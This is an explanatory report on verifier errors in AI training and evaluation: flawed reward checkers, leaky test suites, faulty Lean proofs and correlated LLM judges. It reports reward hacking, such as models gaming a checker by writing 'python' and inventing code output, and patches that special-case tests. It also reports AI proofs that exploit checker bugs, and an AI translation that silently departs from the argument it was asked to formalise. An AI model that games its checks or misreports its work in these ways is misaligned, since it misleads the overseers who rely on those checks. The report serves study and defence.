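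Suppose the verifier always passes one kind of wrong output, which makes up a tenth of the model's wrong outputs, and rejects all the others. Then $a$ is 0.1 and, with $b$ still at 0.2, $J$ starts at 0.7. Training will favour this kind of wrong output over right outputs, even though the starting value of $J$ suggests that training will go well, because this kind earns 1 every time and a right output earns 0.8 on average. As it becomes more common among the model's wrong outputs, $a$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards −0.2.

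Systematic false negatives usually do less damage because the model can learn to avoid them, for example by leaving out a full stop, which doesn't make the answer worse. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every right answer that was in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models got better at the task after a delay.

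Egashira and colleagues studied false positives by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They took a checker that was always right and introduced one flaw in it at a time.

| Planted flaw | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | It rose more slowly to about the usual level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | It rose more slowly to about the usual level |
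| Passes answers that are fairly close | It stopped rising too early |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | It stopped rising too early |
| Passes anything containing "python" | It fell almost to zero |

According to Gupta and Joshi, the "Certainly" run ended at 64.3% accuracy and the "python" run at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a run with a flawless checker. Accuracy was so much lower in the "python" run because the model, besides writing that word, wrote a program and made up its output, since it had no way to run the code. A model that opens with "Certainly!" can still do the sum properly.

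Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain a trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ the amount by which output $y$ would beat the average under a perfect checker. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their $C(t)$ was negative, but only to an early halt if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C(t)$ mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

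In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how well the model would turn out. Training stalled when the checker accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one. When it accepted such answers on only one side, it made fewer mistakes but the model ended up worse, probably because training pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

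### The leaky test suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project had written about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, keeping everything else the same. Zhang had fixed the main analysis in advance.

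The original tests rewarded many programs that the extra tests reject. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on tasks they hadn't trained on. The data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang set in advance. Two more model families also stayed within the limit.

The wrong programs didn't become more common during training, and untrained models already wrote programs with the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but didn't introduce new ones. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either.

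The two studies seem to disagree about how harmful systematic false positives are, but their errors differ in how widely they were rewarded. Writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, so the habit could spread to all of them. An MBPP leak usually rewards a mistake that works only on one task, so the models had little to generalize. On the 77 training tasks where Zhang had found leaks beforehand, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173 tasks. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

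This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it directly. A direct test would vary how widely a loophole works while keeping the rest of the training the same. Zhang's models were also very small and trained for only 400 steps. A stronger model might learn a habit that works on every leaky task, such as looking for the tests and writing special cases for them. Some of the patches in Rajan's audits do this. One checked for the random numbers that the test used and looked up the answers in a table.

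Zhang also had to decide which of the rewarded programs were really wrong, since the extra tests also contain mistakes. A first set of rules classified 69% of the 2,821 suspicious programs as wrong. As the audit found more faults in the extra tests, the share fell to 60% and then to 48%. Relying on the extra tests alone would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

### What the training record can't show

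In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers can't, in general, detect accepted errors from the record of training alone, for example by looking for a sudden rise in reward. This holds even when the record includes every prompt, output and verdict and all the model's internal numbers, but no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

The `largest` program shows why. It is correct if the user wants it only for lists of prices, but it is an accepted error if some lists may contain nothing but negative numbers. In both cases it passes the tests, the model gets the same reward, and training continues the same way. The two records are identical, so any method that looks only at the record can't distinguish the cases and will raise the alarm equally often in both.

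Moya and colleagues prove two further limits. First, even if a developer knows that some accepted outputs are wrong, no method is guaranteed to identify them from the record alone. For any accepted output, there is a possible truth that fits the record and under which the method is wrong at least half the time. Second, no adjustment to training is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also losing correct outputs. The accepted outputs that are right under one possible truth can be wrong under another, and vice versa, so an adjustment that helps under one harms under the other.

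Reading the outputs can still be useful, because a reader can bring information from outside the verifier. A programmer who reads `largest` and thinks of negative numbers is using knowledge of what the user wants, which isn't in the record. Similarly, a sudden rise in reward can be a useful warning to someone who knows from experience what usually causes one.

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether particular accepted outputs are correct. Their method uses the results to push the model away from accepted errors without changing how fast the overall acceptance rate is rising. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, so the acceptance rate is the rate of correct outputs plus the rate of accepted errors. If the method makes accepted errors less common without affecting the total, correct outputs must become more common by the same amount.

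In one test, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted output, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were.

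The mathematical guarantee requires the audits to cover all the accepted errors the model produces, which is more demanding than that last figure suggests. The experiment did well with less coverage, probably because all its accepted errors came from copying the hint, and a few examples are enough to expose a single trick. A test suite with a different gap in every task would be harder to fix this way.

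The audits must also be correct. In the digit task, a program could compute the true answer. But in Rajan's audit of training data, two language models applied the same rubric to the same 169 suspicious patches and disagreed about whether the patch was wrong in 21% of cases. A developer who uses such verdicts as audits in training adds a second fallible evaluator, though one that can examine code the tests never run.

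## Formal proof checkers: what an accepted proof establishes

A test suite tries some inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that `largest`, the short program that fails on [−4, −2], gives the right result for every non-empty list. If the lists may contain negative numbers, the claim is false, so it has no proof. If the programmer restricts the claim to lists of natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), it is true, and a proof checker can accept a proof that covers infinitely many lists. The program still returns 0 for [−4, −2]. Whether the proof is useful depends on which lists the user has, and the checker does not check that.

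### Statement, proof and kernel

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, prefers Lean to other proof assistants mainly for its library, Mathlib. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that people can use in new proofs.

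Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces the notation with a theorem that 2 equals 2:

```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `by`. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of any proof, with a warning, so the statement is still unproved. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, which makes Lean check that the two sides are the same, gives a real proof.

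A longer proof goes through four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes the statement, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
2. They write the proof as a series of instructions called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction".
3. Lean runs the tactics and builds a proof term, a complete record of every logical step.
4. The kernel goes through the proof term and accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of Lean's logic.

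Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel should reject a faulty proof term whether it comes from a buggy tactic, a careless student or a language model.

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used", as Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why*. Most Lean mathematics starts from three axioms, in addition to the built-in rules of the logic. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same (as with 1/2 and 2/4), and one lets them choose an element from any non-empty collection. Authors can also add their own axioms. Someone who writes `axiom h : P` can then "prove" P by citing `h`. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, including any that an author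 has added.

Even if the kernel works perfectly, the formal statement of an accepted proof may not be the theorem the author had in mind, and the proof in the paper published alongside the code can be wrong. People often assume that acceptance rules out such errors.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, writing for the Xena Project, set out four questions for readers who hear that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean. Slightly reworded, they are:

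1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem it states?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to state it in Lean amounts to this:

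$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, since false statements can be grammatical, but it won't accept a proof of it as long as the kernel works.

Someone trying to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone tried to repair the example by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but typed `a < 0` instead of `a > 0`, the theorem would apply to no numbers, because no natural number is below zero. It would therefore be trivially true, and the checker would accept a one-line proof of it.

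A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either slip at once, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. To know what it proved, a reader has to check around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against a definition that gets one of the groups wrong, since the classification would then probably be false, but weaker evidence against one that accidentally describes too many groups, because a longer list of permitted groups makes the theorem easier to prove.

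Sometimes the theorem in the formal code is not the paper's main theorem. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 papers from October 2026 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code and the papers matched, but it published them together, so a reader could easily assume that they did.

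Answering the second question, whether the code compiles, can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. His own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

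Lean code can compile without proving its theorem. It may contain a `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, or an extra axiom, or it may exploit a bug in the software around the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in one Lean tactic let it report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a later bug in how Lean handles text, since patched, to produce a bogus proof with Lean's usual check marks beside it.

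*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, along with code written to mislead the user. It recommends checking both with comparator, a separate tool that permits only a conservative set of axioms and excludes some risky tactics.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. The site reports in *The Footprint Moved* that six kernels accepted all 26 files after some repairs, but that thirteen statements on the site had claimed more than the files proved. Two of the files had also stopped compiling under newer versions of Lean although their theorems were fine, so a failure to compile is poor evidence that a theorem is false.

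### Faulty statements in benchmarks

Mistakes in formal statements also affect the benchmarks that developers use to compare theorem-proving models. Gupta and Joshi cite *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audited five Lean benchmarks. Automatic checkers examined 13 versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings.

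Most of these findings are warnings, and some are harmless. On the ProverBench benchmark, a language model dismissed about a third of the findings in a second review. The total of 4,833 also counts a problem again each time it appears in another version of the same benchmark, so dividing it by 10,000 doesn't give an error rate. For 398 of the findings, the checkers proved the fault mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Half of those 398 came from ProverBench files that used an axiom or an unfinished proof.

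Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean gives every calculation an answer, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. The usual rule that a − b + b equals a therefore fails for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. An author who forgets this can turn a true theorem into a false one without getting a compiler error.

In other cases the original problem was wrong. One ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula

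$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n, \qquad u = y - 2x$$

But x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation, and then u = 1, so the left-hand side is √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The author had swapped x and u. With u + x√3 on the left, the same solution gives 1, which is the power with n = 0. The Lean version has the same swap and also leaves out the definition of u.

Such faults can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with proven faults, all unprovable as written, and neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores. When people repaired the weakened statements in the benchmark ProofNet, the tested models' pass rates fell. The AI system Aristotle once solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended,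 and nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof.

An unexpectedly easy proof can be a sign that the statement is wrong. Language models can also help find faults in statements, but they raise many false alarms, so a person still has to decide which reported faults matter. On a test set of 92 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real.

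### Is this Yang–Mills theory?

Researchers have to make the same judgment without an answer key. In autumn 2026, OpenAI produced a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theories describe forces between particles, and mathematicians had long wanted a proof that one of them makes mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, reviewed the result.

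In an early update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were checking whether the formal definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By November 25 they had found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

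The kernel correctly accepted the proof of the first theorem. The proof was valid, but the theorem was too weak, and only someone who knows what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory" could see that. The committee members could have overlooked it too, so their acceptance is strong evidence about the theorem's meaning, but it is less conclusive than a kernel's check that a proof follows the rules. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a failure that proof checkers don't test for.

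### The false Collatz disproof

Buzzard's fourth question, about bugs in the kernel, might have seemed far-fetched until July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both the official kernel and nanoda, a kernel written independently in another language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would also have proved the conjecture.

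Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the official kernel omitted a check on certain complicated definitions of data, called nested inductive types. If such a definition had a parameter that it never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without inspecting it, so a proof could hide an ill-formed expression there. Nanoda did inspect such parameters, but an old version had an unrelated bug and failed to check a name inside one kind of expression, which was the kind hidden in the proof. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers wrote a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report.

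A second checker adds much confidence if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. These two bugs were unrelated, yet one proof got past both. An ordinary proof with ordinary mistakes will hardly ever trigger two unrelated bugs, but someone looking for a proof that both checkers accept can construct one that does. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

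### Is there too much in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design invites such bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares Lean with the HOL family of proof assistants, whose kernels assume little beyond basic logic. Their developers build data types and recursive functions from that logic. This is hard work, but a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction, because it happens outside the kernel. Lean's kernel, by contrast, handles nested inductive types itself.

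Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proof terms so that a second program can check them. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through, and in the Collatz case nanoda failed as well. He advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, and accepts that Isabelle has had bugs too.

The claim about independent checkers looked weaker two days after Paulson's post, when de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI system had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But the search was meant to find bugs, and nobody had put forward a false theorem that nanoda exposed.

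Paulson's critics concede part of his point about the size of the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that bugs were more likely in the code for nested inductive types because it involves intricate bookkeeping. But he thinks people exaggerated the worry about the underlying theory, which always seemed plausible to him.

Hales addresses worries about the logic itself. Lean uses a type theory, a kind of logic Bertrand Russell introduced to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets that aren't elements of themselves. In type theory, writing down such a set is a grammatical error. For mathematicians more used to set theory, Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into this kind of type theory. A version of the type theory also translates back into set theory with extra axioms about very large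 sets. Roughly speaking, a contradiction in the type theory would then mean a contradiction in that strengthened set theory, which would be much more surprising than a bug in Lean. This is reassuring about the rules, but the Collatz bug was a failure to apply them correctly.

### Verified kernels

One response to programming mistakes in a kernel is to prove that the kernel has none. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. The most unusual is con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), "consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a collection of sets that makes it all true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof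 of one if it runs as written.

That last condition may fail because the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may contain bugs. Breitner used AI to produce con-ron, a translation of the checker into a second programming language, Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking method. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so speed isn't a problem. It was one of the tools people used when they rushed to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

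Breitner began this work partly because people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug when it couldn't find a proof. He has not yet seen an agent try this in Lean without being asked. The DeepSeek proofs that relied on a faulty tactic are a fairly close example, although that bug was outside the kernel and the model may have found it by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models to exploit any such loophole if training rewards them for it.

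The new arrangement is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The risk seems small, since Claude's proof would have to contain a mistake that matched the bug, and Breitner would have to miss it while supervising. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the models is consistent, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

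### Gödel's theorems

Kurt Gödel showed why in 1931. Take any formal system S whose proofs a computer can check and which includes basic arithmetic. Gödel constructed a statement G, in the language of arithmetic, that amounts to "S does not prove G". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S proves G.
2. The proof is something that a calculation can check, and S can do calculations. So S also proves that "S proves G".
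3. But G amounts to the denial of "S proves G". So S proves a statement and its denial, and is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G. That is what G claims, so G is true.

This is half of the first incompleteness theorem. A consistent system of this kind can't prove every true statement, so "true" can't mean "provable in S". We can prove G in a stronger system, such as S with the consistency of S added as an axiom, but that system also has true statements it can't prove.

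The second theorem follows because S can carry out the argument above, and so can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove "S is consistent", it would prove G, and we have just seen that a consistent system doesn't prove G. So a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust it. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

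By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's consistency cannot be proved in Lean unless Lean is inconsistent. Breitner and Claude therefore needed a further assumption to prove in Lean that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a contradiction. Most mathematicians already rely on the assumption they made.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem matters less in everyday work with Lean than its fame suggests. When a model fails to prove a statement, it is usually because the statement is false or the proof is hard to find. Still, the lack of an accepted proof does not establish that a statement is false, and Gödel's theorem implies that this would hold even with unlimited time and a perfect kernel.

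### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Until recently, people translated written proofs into formal ones by hand. The formalization of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour and ran to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Few people will compare a translation of that length with the original, and Lean can accept the translation even if the original is wrong.

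In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have concluded that the false argument was sound.

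The usual procedure makes this predictable. The AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues also gave the model a correct proof about matrices, and it returned a valid Lean proof that used a different argument.

Their main case is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a long paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F, written N⁻¹F, and bounds its size in terms of F. The paper and the closest matching Lean theorem give different bounds:

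$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The $C^m$ size of a function covers the function and its derivatives up to order $m$. To bound the $C^m$ size of the solution, the paper uses derivatives of $F$ up to order $m+4$, and the Lean code uses derivatives up to order $m+5$. The Lean bound is weaker because it depends on one more derivative of $F$.

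The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves of frequency k. If F has m + j well-behaved derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about $(1+|k|)^{-(m+j)}$. Solving the equation can multiply this by $1+|k|$, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to $|k|^m$, which leaves

$$(1+|k|)^{-(j-1)}$$

In two dimensions, the total over all k is finite if the exponent j − 1 is greater than 2. The paper takes j = 4 and the Lean code takes j = 5, giving exponents of 3 and 4, which are both large enough. The paper's bound therefore looks right, given the estimate it uses for solving the equation, but it isn't the bound that Lean checked.

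In a second, larger mismatch, the Lean code proves a different bound for an estimate about pressure, using a substantially different method. Bastounis and colleagues found both mismatches with help from GPT-6 Astra, and expect that there are more.

Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code gives no guarantee that it is right, so it needs the same peer review as any other proof.

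Whether this is a fault in the Lean code depends on the code's purpose. People who formalize proofs by hand also change the argument when it suits them. Lee describes a sphere-packing project whose team replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument that was easier to formalize. This misled nobody, because the aim was to confirm the theorem. But OpenAI describes its code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, and a reader could reasonably take that to include the lemma with four derivatives.

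An author who wants to know whether their own argument works needs a formal translation that keeps its steps, and someone then has to compare the two. Fukui found the gap in his proof about magic squares because the formalization followed his manuscript closely enough to reach it. An AI that was free to use any argument might have avoided the gap without mentioning it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the need for this comparison, because somebody still has to check that the English version matches both the code and the original paper.

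They also argue that no program could reliably translate every text faithfully. Doing so requires resolving ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, and they show that this is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in all cases. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so a careful reader or a good model can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as their own work on Navier–Stokes shows.

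A mathematician who wants to use OpenAI's main theorem can rely on the Lean code once someone has checked that it states that theorem. To use the lemma with four derivatives, the mathematician has to read the proof in the paper, unless the version with five is enough.

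## When evaluators disagree about a matter of fact

A rater may approve an answer that a checker rejects, and three careful readers may outvote two others about why a council closed a footbridge. If the question has one right answer, at least one evaluator is wrong. That needn't be true when people disagree over values or how to read the question. It is hard to recover the right verdict from conflicting ones, and there is usually no better authority to ask.

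### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Second rater approves | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater approves | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First rater rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 outputs, but two people who approve most things will often agree by luck. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would approve 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of outputs and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would agree 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement $A$ exceeds this chance agreement $C$, as a share of the most it could:

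$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all rate every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters skip items.

Accurate raters can still have a low kappa. If half of the outputs are correct, two raters who are each right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated have a kappa of 0.64. If 95% are correct, their kappa falls to 0.25, because two raters who approve most outputs would often agree by chance.

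A high kappa does not show that raters' labels are correct. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two raters who are wrong every time agree perfectly. It is more likely that two raters are right about 80% of outputs and are misled by the same passages in the rest, which also gives a kappa of 1.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. In the table, one of the two raters must be wrong about each of the 25 disputed outputs, so at least 25 of their 200 verdicts are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. The 75 agreements don't give a useful lower bound on that average.

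People can also produce agreement without getting closer to the truth. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. The coders largely agreed, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five LLM judges scored news summaries against a rubric, and one of them also rewrote the criteria on which the panel had split most often. After the rewrite, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with expert ratings of the same summaries didn't detectably change. With medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste, but judges could easily come to agree more without becoming more accurate on a factual criterion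 too, since clearer wording can lead them all to the same mistake.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used one LLM judge to label answers to legal questions and built pairs of better and worse answers from its labels. When they rebuilt the pairs from other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner. This agreement is good evidence that the choice of judge hardly mattered, but much weaker evidence that the labels are right.

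### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. Suppose that each judge is right with the same probability $p$, that $p$ is above one half, and that the judges' votes are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right the more judges there are, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

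$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three judges each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right about 90% of the time.

| How often each judge is right | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
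|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 80% on most questions, 30% on the misleading fifth | 70% | 76% | 80% |

The second row shows that adding judges makes a panel less accurate if each judge is wrong more often than right. The last row is closer to what happens with real raters. The judges are still right 70% of the time on average, but a fifth of the questions contain something that misleads most of them, such as a serious-sounding inspection three weeks before a bridge closes. A larger panel is more likely to be wrong on those questions, so even a million judges would be right on only the other 80%.

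According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be dependent even if the voters never talked to each other, because shared evidence, a shared language or even a hot room can push them towards the same verdict. We could restore independence by considering only questions on which all these influences are the same. But some of those groups of questions will be misleading, so voters will usually get them wrong, which violates the theorem's other condition, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The entry concludes that the two conditions are almost never justified together, and that huge groups are not infallible, though larger groups may still be more reliable than smaller ones.

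### Nine judges, about two votes

Language models trained on similar text have a great many influences in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test they had to pick the better of two responses on 1,000 items with fixed right answers. Kohli recorded where each judge went wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes, for $k$ judges:

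$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} \approx 2$$

The majority was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge 95.5%. Kohli estimated that a majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 99.5% of the time. According to the formula, adding more judges of this kind could never provide the equivalent of more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent votes.

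Three further tests asked how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The judges' answers amounted to between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes. In the test that Kohli analyses most closely, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges. These tests counted the most popular answer among 100 people as correct, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. That concern doesn't apply to the test with fixed answers, where the judges were at least as strongly correlated.

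Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent similar errors. In the main test, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined judges from different companies, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Newer models may differ, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern. On 92 medical items that another automated judge had got wrong, three LLM judges repeated its mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated.

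Replacing the panel with the best judge requires correct answers to find out which judge is best, and Kohli had them. A developer who has them for a few hundred outputs can identify the best judge the same way, and might gain more from that than from six extra judges.

### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was doctors who record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, go back and forth between two unknowns:

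1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as right and estimate each rater's error rates. If the guess puts 60 of 100 outputs down as correct, and a rater approved 54 of those and 4 of the other 40, the rater seems to pass 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones.
3. Use everyone's error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

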